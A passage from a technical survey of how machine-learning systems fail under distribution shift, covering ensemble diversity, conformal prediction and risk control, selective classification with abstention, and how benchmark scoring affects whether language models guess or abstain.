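Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one bad program accounted for more than half of the 387, and the other 47 averaged about 173. About 68% of the groups never failed. The rest failed on about 416 inputs on average, almost as many as the 419 on which programs with the shared mistake tended to fail.

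### Differences that might break a common failure

Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers create diversity deliberately, by looking for causes that could disable several parts at once and changing the design to remove them. For an AI system, this could mean adding data from a group of patients missing from the training set, or using a second method that doesn't depend on the same encoder.

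Adding a second kind of sensor goes further than combining models, because it changes the input itself. A dim lamp can cause errors in every model that uses photographs of a part, but it doesn't affect a scale that weighs the part. The scale may miss a hairline crack, though, and different devices can still share a cause of failure. Knight and Leveson cite an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three components of a triply redundant system. The experiments above didn't vary the sensor, so they can't show how much a second one would help.

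Some safety systems stop when their members disagree, instead of taking a vote. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps. If their outputs kept differing, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over. Swedish railways turned the signals red when two programs gave different results. This approach catches an error by either program if the other is right, but it needs a safe fallback and can't catch an error that both make.

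A builder should therefore test the whole ensemble, on changed inputs as well as familiar ones. The ensemble needs as many error-free cases as a single model would. Multiplying the members' error rates can't replace this test, because it assumes that their errors are independent. Testing can't confirm that independence at very low failure rates, as Butler and Finelli warned.

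## Setting error rates with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction guarantees a limit on how often it will be wrong, which recalibration and ensembles do not. The builder chooses an error rate, such as 5%, and for each new case the method returns a set of answers that omits the true one no more often than that. The guarantee holds for any model, but only if the new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases.

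### The algorithm

The usual version is split conformal prediction, which Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, trace back to work from 2002. It needs a trained classifier, n calibration cases that played no part in the training, and an error target α:

1. For each calibration case, compute a score that is high when the true answer fits the classifier's output badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to the true answer.
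2. Sort the scores and use the k-th smallest as the cutoff, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
3. For a new case, compute the score of every possible answer and keep the answers that score at or below the cutoff.

With 99 calibration cases and an error target of 5%, k is 0.95 × 100 = 95, so the cutoff is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.92, the prediction set contains every answer with a probability of at least 8%. If the classifier gives a new scan 85% for "benign", 10% for "malignant" and 5% for "infection", the set is "benign or malignant". If it gives 97%, 2% and 1%, the set contains only "benign".

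To prove this, we add the unknown score of the new case's true answer to the 99 calibration scores, which makes 100 scores. If the cases are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. If its rank is 95 or lower, at most 94 calibration scores are below it, so it is at or below the cutoff and the set contains the true answer. Otherwise, the set misses the true answer. Coverage is therefore 95/100, and ties can only raise it.

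This argument holds however accurate the classifier is. A classifier that guesses at random gets the same guarantee, but its sets contain nearly every answer.

The 95% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets, like an anomaly detector's false-alarm rate. With 99 independent calibration cases, there is a 44% chance that the system's true coverage is below 95%, and a 2.5% chance that it is below 90%. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, warn that a 90% target may yield only about 85% coverage when the calibration set is small. A builder who needs a guarantee for one system can choose a stricter cutoff, as Deng did for false-alarm rates.

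### Coverage for a class, a group or a single patient

Suppose 1% of patients are ill, and a system's prediction set for every patient contains only "healthy". Its coverage is 99%, which exceeds a 95% target, yet it misses every ill patient. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*. If a model has memorised 90% of a population, it can reach 90% coverage by covering only those people.

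**Coverage per class** fixes the problem in the first example. The builder runs the algorithm separately for each class, so ill patients have their own cutoff and at most 5% of them get a set without "ill". This also protects against label shift, because new ill patients are still exchangeable with the old ones. However, every class needs enough calibration cases, at least 19 for a 5% target.

**Coverage per group** works the same way, with a separate cutoff for each group, such as each scanner or age band. The builder has to name the groups in advance, and any group left out gets no protection. An alternative is to protect every group above a certain size. Barber and colleagues show that a method with 99.5% average coverage has at least 95% coverage in any group that makes up a tenth of the population, because even if all the errors fell in that group, they would affect only 5% of it. They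 also prove that no method can do much better than this crude solution without assumptions about the data.

**Coverage per input** would mean that the set contains the correct answer 95% of the time for patients with exactly the same scan. Vovk proved in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible distribution. Barber and colleagues restate the result for numerical predictions, such as blood pressure forecasts, by showing that a method with this guarantee must give intervals of infinite average length at almost every input that has no probability of occurring twice. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) likewise describes the resulting sets as trivial.

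Conformal prediction can't guarantee coverage for an individual scan, because the calibration set contains no other case with exactly the same scan. The true answer could follow a different pattern for that scan, and no amount of data from other scans could rule this out. A large dataset can give approximate coverage for each scan under the extra assumption that similar scans have similar answers. A doctor who uses conformal prediction can therefore tell a patient how often prediction sets contain the true answer across the clinic, but not how likely this patient's set is to contain it.

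### A target of 1 in 10,000

For an error target of 1 in 10,000, the algorithm needs at least 9,999 calibration cases. With 9,998, k rounds up to 9,999, but there is no 9,999th smallest score, so the cutoff is infinite by convention and every set contains every possible answer. If the target applies to ill patients separately, the builder needs at least 9,999 ill patients.

With exactly 9,999 cases, the cutoff is the largest calibration score, so a single wrong label can determine it. If one scan of a healthy patient is labeled "ill" and the classifier rightly gives "ill" almost no probability, the cutoff will be close to 1 and almost every answer will pass. If radiologists mislabel 1 scan in 1,000, the set will contain about ten mislabeled scans.

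Even with perfect labels, there is a 37% chance that the finished system misses the true answer more often than 1 time in 10,000. To reduce this chance to 5%, the builder needs 29,956 cases, the same number required for a test with no failures.

Strict targets are also very sensitive to shift. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. A miss is an event, so if the distance between old and new cases is d, the error rate can rise from α to as much as α + d. Suppose 1 patient in 1,000 now has a disease that did not exist before, so d is 0.001:

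| Error target | Worst error rate after the shift |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11 in 10,000 |

In the worst case, a shift too small to matter at the 5% target adds ten times the error that the strictest target allows. A new disease produces this worst case, because even a prediction set containing every label the classifier has would miss it.

### Coverage during COVID-19

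Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, measured coverage before and after a real disruption. The data came from a supply chain, and the eight tasks were to predict details of orders, such as the payment terms or the sales office. Lee trained gradient-boosted decision trees on data from before February 2020, calibrated them on data from February to July 2020 with a 90% target, and tested them on later data. These are averages over 50 models per task:

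| Task | Possible answers | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Trade terms of an order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| Trade terms of an item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% |

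Each task had more than 35,000 calibration cases, so small samples don't explain the failures. Standard tests for distribution shift detected a shift in all eight tasks, but their results were almost unrelated to how far coverage fell.

The models that failed worst relied heavily on a single feature. For shipping condition and sales group, that feature was the sales document number, and hardly any document numbers in the training data appeared in the test data. A careful builder might have left it out. But in a similar test on data from before the pandemic, coverage fell far less, so the choice of feature was probably not the only cause.

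Lee proposes checking before deployment what share of a model's total feature importance comes from its top feature. Across 16 tasks from nine domains, this share had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the loss of coverage. A high share is only a warning sign, since the sales office model got 43% of its importance from one feature, above Lee's suggested limit of 40%, but lost almost no coverage. The correlation was also much weaker for random forests and neural networks.

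### A good average with a class that is never covered

In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) looked at coverage for each class separately. They used CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, three families of vision-language models that classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. They calibrated the models on ImageNet photographs with a 90% coverage target, then tested them on sketches of the same 1,000 classes.

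Average coverage was about 86% for all three, but 10–12% of the classes had coverage below 70%, and the worst class had 0%. Chance can't explain this, because with 50 sketches per class, a method with 90% coverage in every class would almost never fall below 70% in any of them.

Most of the images whose prediction sets missed the true class were ones the models also misclassified. The set contained the true class 97–99% of the time when a model's top answer was right, but only 65–75% of the time when it was wrong. For a builder who wants the set to catch the classifier's mistakes, coverage among those mistakes is more relevant than average coverage, which was much higher.

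Sharma and Dutta then tried several repairs. The results for CLIP were:

| Method | Data needed from the new setting | Average coverage | Coverage of worst class | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff from photographs | None | 86.2% | 0% | 27 |
| One cutoff per class from photographs | None | 87.3% | 0% | 45 |
| Conf-OT, which realigns old and new scores | Unlabelled sketches | 89.8% | 0% | 28 |
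| One cutoff per class from sketches | Labelled sketches | 91.1% | 75% | 39 |

Conf-OT restored average coverage almost completely but left the worst class with zero coverage. A builder who checked only the average would have concluded that the problem was solved. When the target was raised to 99.9%, the worst class still had only 31% coverage, and the average prediction set contained 453 of the 1,000 classes.

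The failing classes were also hard to predict, because a class's accuracy, confidence and coverage on photographs had almost no relation to its coverage on sketches. Larger models were more accurate, but 10–13% of classes still had coverage below 70%. These models date from 2021 to 2023, so newer ones may do better on sketches. Even so, average coverage is not a reliable measure of coverage for the class that matters.

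### Weighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani and colleagues proposed a repair for covariate shift in 2019. Let w(x) be how many times as common an input x is in use as in the calibration data. Each calibration case then gets the weight

w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

where x is the new input. The new case has a weight too, which the method assigns to an infinite score. The cutoff is the smallest score at which the total weight of the scores up to that point reaches 1 − α. If every w is 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

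At the hospital where the old scanner's share of patients rises from 50% to 90%, old-scanner cases have w = 1.8 and new-scanner cases have w = 0.2. With 50 calibration cases from each scanner, the weight on the infinite score for a new patient on the old scanner is 1.8/101.8, or about 1.8%. A 5% target is still possible, but with a 1% target this patient's prediction set includes every answer, even though 100 cases would have been enough without weighting. For a target of 1 in 10,000 and an input that has become ten times as common, the builder needs about 100,000 calibration cases.

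The guarantee assumes that the relation between input and answer has not changed and that w is known. In practice, people estimate w by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that w can't be estimated reliably for inputs as complex as text prompts. Images probably pose a similar problem. If a new scanner leaves a recognisable trace in every image, the new images are out-of-distribution and weighting can't help.

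### Bounding the loss of coverage

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, make no assumption about the kind of shift. The builder fixes weights between 0 and 1 in advance, for example giving recent cases more weight than old ones. They prove that

loss of coverage ≤ Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σᵢ wᵢ)

Here dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole dataset changes if calibration case i and the new case swap places. If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the two cases' distributions. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long period, while the weighted version stayed close to the target.

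The bound holds for any shift, but calculating it requires the distances, which depend on answers that nobody has yet. It is also hard to use for strict targets. Suppose the data drift by the same total variation distance with every new case, and the builder lets the weights fall as fast as the target allows. If the guaranteed error rate may be at most twice the target, the drift per case can be about 1 in 760 for a 5% target, but only about 1 in 200 million for a target of 1 in 10,000. A strict target needs many calibration cases, so the builder has to include older ones, which differ more from today's. The actual loss may be much smaller than this worst case, but the builder can't rely on that.

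### Adjusting after every answer

Gibbs and Candès suggested in 2021 that the system should adjust its working error rate αₜ after each case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers αₜ, which makes the next sets larger. Over a long period, the average error rate approaches the target whatever the shift.

The method needs the true answer after every case, and it adjusts only after errors have happened. If the system wrongly clears a patient, it doesn't record the miss unless someone follows up, and a correction made after the patient dies can help only later patients.

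A strict target also makes αₜ fall much more after a miss than it rises after a success. With a target error rate of 1 in 10,000 and a step size of 0.005, a single miss can push αₜ below zero, and every prediction set then contains every possible answer. Each success raises αₜ by only 0.0000005, so it takes about 9,800 cases to get back to zero. A smaller step would prevent this, but the system would then adapt more slowly to a real shift.

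In the COVID-19 tasks, this method raised coverage by 48 to 72 percentage points for the three models that had failed worst. For shipping condition, the sets grew to about 30% of the 45 possible answers, which Lee still considers usable. For sales group, they contained 74–89% of the 459 possible answers, so they gave the user very little information.

### Controlling a cost instead of a miss rate

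Risk control extends conformal prediction to errors of different sizes. For example, a system that outlines tumours could have a loss equal to the share of the tumour it leaves out. The builder makes the outline more generous until

(total loss on the calibration cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ target

where B is the largest loss that a single case can have. The guarantee is that the expected loss on a new case stays within the target. It requires exchangeability and a loss that never increases as the output becomes more cautious.

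This looks well suited to systems where some errors are fatal and others are trivial, but it needs many calibration cases when B, the largest possible loss, is far above the average loss the builder tolerates. If the loss from a fatal error is 10,000 times the loss from asking a doctor, and the builder tolerates an average loss equal to one such referral, n must be at least 9,999 even if no calibration case has any loss. If the loss has no upper limit, the method gives no guarantee. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) addresses data that are not exchangeable, but it starts from the bound of Barber and colleagues, so it also depends on distances that nobody can measure.

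### Using data from the new setting

Unlabelled images from the new setting can help a little. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, changed the appearance of test images and added noise. At the strongest noise, coverage fell to 30% on CIFAR-10 and 24% on handwritten digits, against a target of 80%. On the digits, more than half of the prediction sets were empty, which would at least have alerted a user.

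They then recalibrated on the new images, using the classifier's own answers as labels and replacing them with random labels where the classifier was uncertain. Without the random labels, coverage could not have exceeded the classifier's accuracy, because almost every set would have contained at most the classifier's top answer. Recalibrating raised coverage to 78% on CIFAR-10, where the sets contained almost five of the ten classes on average, but only to 53% on the digits. Their theory assumes that class frequencies stay the same and that the shift moves the images of each class by a limited distance.

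Calibrating on labelled cases from the new setting is more reliable because it makes the calibration cases exchangeable with the new ones again. Zhou and colleagues train a second model on some of these labelled cases to predict where the old classifier will be wrong, and calibrate on the rest. The prediction sets can then grow where the old classifier has become unreliable. The average guarantee holds even if the second model is poor, though the sets may be larger or their coverage less even. For a target error rate of 1 in 10,000, the builder still needs 9,999 labelled cases for calibration alone, and as many new ones after the next shift.

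### Weighted p-values for anomaly detectors

The rank p-values in the section on anomaly detectors come from the same argument as conformal prediction, and weighting can adapt them to covariate shift too. The weighted version is

p = (w(x) + weight of the calibration cases that score at least as high) / (w(x) + weight of all calibration cases)

*Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) proves that weighted conformal p-values keep the false-alarm rate for a single case at the chosen level if the weights are correct.

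A factory that checks thousands of parts may care more about the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the standard way to keep this rate at or below a chosen limit q. It sorts the p-values of m cases from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most qk/m, and flags the first k cases.

This works when the p-values are unweighted and the normal cases are exchangeable. In a demonstration on space shuttle data, *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) set q to 20%. The detector caught 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alarms were false.

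But the procedure can miss anomalies when they are rare. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 calibration cases, 1,000 new cases and a q of 10%. The smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, so the procedure flags either no cases or at least ten. A perfect detector finds every anomaly if the batch contains ten, but only about 3% of them on average if it contains five. The builder would need 9,999 calibration cases for the procedure to be able to flag a single anomaly on its own.

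The proof that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate requires a certain kind of positive dependence among the p-values, and Jin and Candès showed that weighted p-values may lack it. They proposed another procedure that provably controls the rate, but left open whether Benjamini–Hochberg can fail to do so with weighted p-values.

Lim (2026) proved in *Almost Controlled* that the false discovery rate can exceed its target, q. All the p-values use the same calibration set, so if that set contains too few heavily weighted cases, the p-values all change together. This can make the procedure flag more cases just when normal cases are more likely to be among them. In one example with 80 calibration cases, eight new cases and a q of 10%, the false discovery rate is 11.4%.

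This excess is small, and it took extreme weights to produce, with the largest 137 times the smallest. The largest excess Lim found was 51%, which would turn 10% into about 15%, with even more extreme weights. Lim also gives a stricter value of q that restores the guarantee. Badly estimated weights are probably a greater danger in practice. Another problem is that controlling the false discovery rate limits wasted inspections rather than missed faults, which matter more where a missed anomaly can kill.

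### Language models

Conformal prediction applies directly to multiple-choice questions, where the prediction set contains some of the options. Lin and colleagues calibrated 16 open models on one MMLU subject and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Every model had coverage well below the 90% target on some pairs, and several models fell short on more than half of them.

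Their correction gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. A separate model turns each question into a list of 384 numbers, so questions with similar meanings get similar lists. A classifier learns to distinguish the calibration questions' lists from the new questions' lists, and its output provides the weights. This raised the median coverage of all 16 models but made the prediction sets modestly larger. It helped most on the pairs with the worst coverage.

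The guarantee is weaker than in ordinary conformal prediction. Coverage can fall below the target, and the shortfall is small only if questions with similar lists are about equally hard for the model. Questions about adult doses and questions about baby doses could have similar lists but very different error rates.

The method also removes a useful safeguard. In the weighting scheme of Tibshirani and colleagues, a new question unlike any calibration question gets a very large weight, so its set contains every answer. Lin and colleagues replace that weight with the largest weight among the calibration questions, because the sets would otherwise often be useless. All new questions in a batch then share one cutoff, however much they differ from the calibration questions. That may be a sensible compromise for a search tool, but it is risky if one wrong answer can kill someone.

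Free text has no fixed list of options, so *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) makes the answer less specific instead of listing alternatives. The method splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence, and keeps only the claims above a cutoff. To set the cutoff, people check the claims in a set of calibration answers, and the builder records the highest confidence of any false claim in each answer, or zero if it has none. With 99 answers and a 5% target, the cutoff is the 95th smallest of these numbers. By the rank argument, at least 95% of the shortened answers then contain no false claim, if the questions are exchangeable.

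The guarantee covers false claims but not missing ones. If an answer about a drug gives the correct dose and warns against taking it with alcohol, the method might delete the warning because the warning's confidence score was too low. The patient could then die even though every remaining claim was true. An empty answer also meets the guarantee. Calibration is difficult when a model repeats the same false claims with high confidence, because they raise the cutoff and the system then deletes many true claims too.

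### Can anyone check the guarantee?

One argument for conformal prediction is that its assumptions are explicit, so an auditor can check them. A conformal guarantee comes with an error rate, the number of calibration cases and the requirement of exchangeability, whereas a neural network's confidence of 99.99% comes with no description of the data it holds for. An auditor can ask where the calibration cases came from and whether the hospital has bought a new scanner since. They can also label some new cases and count the errors.

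Such a count can detect large failures with few labels. In Lee's study, about one set in seven for payment terms contained the true answer after the shift, instead of nine in ten. Ten labelled orders would almost certainly have revealed this. It takes about 400 labelled images to distinguish the 86% coverage on sketches from the promised 90%. Finding the class with no coverage takes labelled images of every class, because nobody knows in advance which one will fail.

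The argument is much weaker for fatal errors. If a shift raises the error rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, an auditor needs about 3,000 labelled cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. If the system is already acting on its answers, that error could kill someone, so the auditor should collect these cases while a person still makes the decisions.

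## Letting the system abstain

A prediction set with several answers leaves the final choice to somebody else. A system can also abstain outright, answering only when its confidence is above a threshold and passing every other case to a person or a fallback. This prevents deaths only if the system's confidence is below the threshold in the cases where it would make a dangerous error, and the person or fallback handles those cases better than the system would have.

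### Error rate against answer rate

Suppose a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. For each threshold, we can measure the share of test cases it answers and the share of those answers that are wrong. Plotting one against the other shows the trade-off between them. If wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than correct ones, the error rate drops quickly as the system answers fewer cases. If some wrong answers have the highest confidence, the system can avoid them only by abstaining on every case.

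Like the AUROC, the curve depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly calibrated system can still abstain well if the builder uses the curve to choose the threshold.

Chow's rule derives the threshold from the costs of errors and deferrals. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, object that such costs are hard to state for, say, an autopilot that hands control back to a driver. In their method the builder chooses an error rate instead:

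1. Sort m labelled cases by confidence.
2. Put the threshold in the middle of the list. Count the n cases above it and the e errors among them.
3. Calculate b, an upper limit on the true error rate above the threshold.
4. If b is below the target, lower the threshold so that the system answers more cases. Otherwise raise it. Repeat from step 2, halving the search range each time.

The limit b is the solution of

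Σⱼ₌₀ᵉ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / ⌈log₂ m⌉

where δ is the chance of failure that the builder accepts. The left side is the probability of seeing e errors or fewer if the true rate were b. Dividing δ by the number of search steps allows for the fact that the method tries several thresholds on the same data.

Geifman and El-Yaniv applied this to a network that classified 93.5% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. They used about 5,000 images to set the threshold, another 5,000 to test it, and a δ of 0.1%:

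| Target error rate | Answer rate on test images | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| 4% | 93.2% | 3.80% |
| 6% | 97.8% | 5.72% |

Abstaining on about a fifth of the images removed most of the errors, but the limits in the paper look too low. For the 1% target, the system made about 31 errors in 3,911 answers on the images used to set the threshold. The formula above gives a limit of about 1.5% for those counts, but the paper reports 0.99%. The error rates on the test images stayed below their targets, but the guarantee holds with less confidence than the stated 99.9%.

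Strict targets need a lot of data here too. For a target error rate of 1 in 10,000 with a δ of 5%, a system that answers half its cases needs about 58,000 answers without an error, which requires about 117,000 labelled cases. Fixing the threshold in advance would roughly halve both numbers.

### Why the guarantee lapses

The method assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Under covariate shift, the earlier bound based on w, the most by which any input has become more common, extends to a system that abstains:

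error rate among answers ≤ w × old error rate among answers × (old answer rate / new answer rate)

If the old error rate was 1%, w is 2 and the answer rate falls from 78% to 39%, the error rate among answers can reach 4%. Part of this increase comes from spreading the same number of errors over half as many answers. The builder can observe the answer rate without labels, but not w.

The ranking can also get worse. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested abstention on increasingly damaged photographs and on cancer images from a new hospital. As the shift grew, abstention no longer separated easy inputs from hard ones, so the results fell further below what a perfect ranking of the same answers would have achieved.

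*Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that a guarantee against arbitrary shift requires either assuming some structure in the data or letting the system abstain on some inputs. It cites PQ learning, a 2020 framework in which the learner gets labelled old data and unlabelled new data. The learner aims to make few errors on the new data while rarely abstaining on data like the old. Nothing limits how often the system abstains on the new data, so after a large shift it might answer hardly anything.

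### Abstention on unfamiliar questions and scans

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) ran an early test of abstention on language. They trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to find answers in Wikipedia passages. Half of the test questions also used Wikipedia passages, and half came from another source, such as news stories or trivia. At a confidence of 60%, the model was right about 80% of the time on the familiar questions but only about 45% of the time on the unfamiliar ones. Any single confidence threshold for answering was therefore too strict for the familiar questions or too lax for the unfamiliar ones.

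To keep 80% of its answers right, the model could answer only 48% of the questions. Kamath and colleagues then trained a second, small model to predict errors from the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest probabilities. Half of its training questions came from a third source that was not in the test. The second model raised the answer rate to 56%, but perfect error prediction would have allowed 75%. When 90% of the answers had to be right, the answer rate was 29% and the best possible was 67%.

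BERT answered 40% to 48% of the questions correctly in four of the five unfamiliar sources, so abstaining on every unfamiliar question would have discarded many correct answers.

Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) show how a whole abstention policy can change at a new site. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, they trained five networks to recognise malignant lumps in the thyroid gland. The system refers an image to a radiologist if the networks disagree too much about it. Otherwise, it advises against a biopsy when the probability of cancer is low, recommends one when the probability is high, and refers the cases in between to the radiologist.

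They froze the system and applied it to a second dataset. The table compares results under the same target for how many images should pass the disagreement check:

| | Original dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 5,000 | 614 |
| AUROC | 0.938 | 0.787 |
| ECE | 0.014 | 0.190 |
| Sent to a radiologist | 31% | 63% |
| Biopsy recommended | 60% | 36% |
| Malignant among recommended biopsies | 95% | 62% |
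| Biopsy advised against | 443 images | 6 images |
| Malignant among those | 14 | 0 |

Abstention gave some protection, since the system declined to answer in twice the share of cases, but its remaining answers were much less reliable. Cancer was rarer in the second dataset (38% of images instead of 72%), but this explains only part of the drop in reliability. If the system had recommended biopsies for malignant and benign images at the same rates as before, about 83% of the recommended biopsies would have been on malignant lumps. Instead, it recommended biopsies for 22% of benign images, up from 10%.

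The absence of missed cancers in the second dataset means little, because with only six images the true rate could be as high as 39%. Even on the original data, the threshold for advising against a biopsy ranged from a 1% to a 38% probability of cancer across five ways of splitting the images. Each split had only 400 images for setting thresholds, and few had low probabilities.

Disagreement among the networks also predicted errors less well than the ensemble's ordinary confidence did. When Sadib and colleagues used confidence for the first check, the share of malignant images wrongly cleared on the original data fell from 0.39% to 0.14%.

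Average accuracy can hide which errors remain. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a classifier of digestive-tract images after the image resolution changed. When the classifier answered only the 25% of cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 68% to 85%. Among those cases, it classified nearly all the normal images correctly but still missed 39% of the abnormal ones.

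### Groups that abstention harms

Abstaining more often can make the remaining answers worse for some people. Consider an invented classifier that looks for fluid around the lungs:

| Patients | All answers | Answers above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated fluid | 40 of 100 right | 10 of 40 right |
| Everyone else | 810 of 900 right | 590 of 600 right |
| Total | 85% right | 94% right |

The threshold improves overall accuracy, but for patients with untreated fluid, accuracy falls from 40% to 25%. In this group, the classifier's errors have higher confidence than its correct answers, so the threshold removes correct answers at a higher rate than errors.

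*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) explains how this can arise. Doctors usually treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a classifier may learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who most need a diagnosis.

They tested five datasets of images and text. Abstention raised average accuracy on all five. Accuracy for the lowest-scoring group, however, fell on photographs of celebrities, rose and fell on three datasets, including the chest X-rays, and rose slowly on the last, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Answering only half the cases on that dataset raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the lowest-scoring group and from 77% to 95% for the next lowest.

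Training the model to be about equally accurate for every group largely fixed the problem, but this requires knowing the groups during training. A builder should at least plot a separate curve for each group whose members could die from an error.

### Detectors that reject uncertain or unfamiliar cases

Anomaly detectors can also abstain. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Rejection* (Perini and Davis, 2023) distinguishes rejecting unfamiliar inputs from rejecting ambiguous ones. Rejecting every unfamiliar input makes little sense for a detector, because anomalies are often unfamiliar and it would abstain on the cases it is meant to find. Ambiguous inputs are those near the alarm threshold, but the usual ways of deciding how close an input must be to be rejected require labelled anomalies.

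Their method needs no labels. It estimates the probability P that a case would raise an alarm if the detector had been fitted to a different sample of the same data, and defines

confidence = |2P − 1|

The detector rejects a case if this confidence is at most 1 − 2e⁻ᵀ, where the builder chooses a T of at least 4. With T = 4, it rejects cases for which P is between about 2% and 98%. If the detector has 1,000 training scores and flags the highest 50, it rejects roughly 3% of new cases, those that would rank between about 37th and 66th. More training data narrows this range.

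Perini and Davis also prove limits on the rejection rate and on the expected cost. But a stable prediction can still be wrong. A cracked part that looks normal to the detector scores far below the threshold whichever sample the detector was fitted to, so the detector passes it with full confidence. If a dimmer lamp pushes every score far above the threshold, the detector flags every part and abstains on none.

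For a classifier, rejecting unfamiliar inputs is more reasonable, but the available scores measure something else. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that many methods treat uncertainty, or distance from the training data in feature space, as if it were unfamiliarity. For example, a classifier may be certain about a new virus that looks like bacterial pneumonia, yet uncertain about a familiar kind of scan that falls halfway between two known diseases. Li and colleagues found that larger models, more data and training on examples of unfamiliar inputs did not remove the problem.

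Fang and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in every situation. Learning to detect them can be impossible when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, so that the same image could belong to either kind. They also found conditions under which detection is learnable, so the result doesn't rule out a detector for a well-understood setting.

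### How grading rewards guessing

A language model can abstain because its confidence falls below a threshold set by the builder, or because it has learned to answer "I don't know". *GLiDE* (2026) points out that an application can combine the two by accepting the model's own abstentions and then deferring any remaining low-confidence answers. The builder can change the threshold for each use, but the learned behaviour depends on the model's training.

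*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual tests discourage models from learning to abstain. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Developers who compete on such tests will tend to produce models that guess. The paper proposes penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question.

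This remedy is limited because a penalty mainly affects how readily a model answers. If the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, a higher penalty makes it abstain on both.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test along these lines, with 6,000 factual questions from fields such as law, health and software. The score is

100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

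where c, p and i are the numbers of correct, partially correct and incorrect answers, and a is the number of abstentions. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than a wrong answer.

A wrong answer costs one point here. More generally, suppose it costs k points and the model has a chance x of being right. Leaving aside partially correct answers, answering beats abstaining only when

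x − k(1 − x) > 0, which means x > k/(1 + k)

With k = 1, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% confident. With k = 100, it needs more than 99%, and a threshold of 99.99% corresponds to k = 9,999. These are the results of two invented models on 1,000 questions, in total points:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 800 | 150 | 50 | 650 | −14,200 |
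| Cautious | 400 | 2 | 598 | 398 | 200 |

The bold model scores much higher at k = 1, but the cautious model scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 2.7 points. At k = 100, the bold model scores far below a model that never answers. The cautious model's score there is positive but uncertain. It made two errors in 1,000 questions, but its true error rate could be about 6 in 1,000, which would make its expected score negative.

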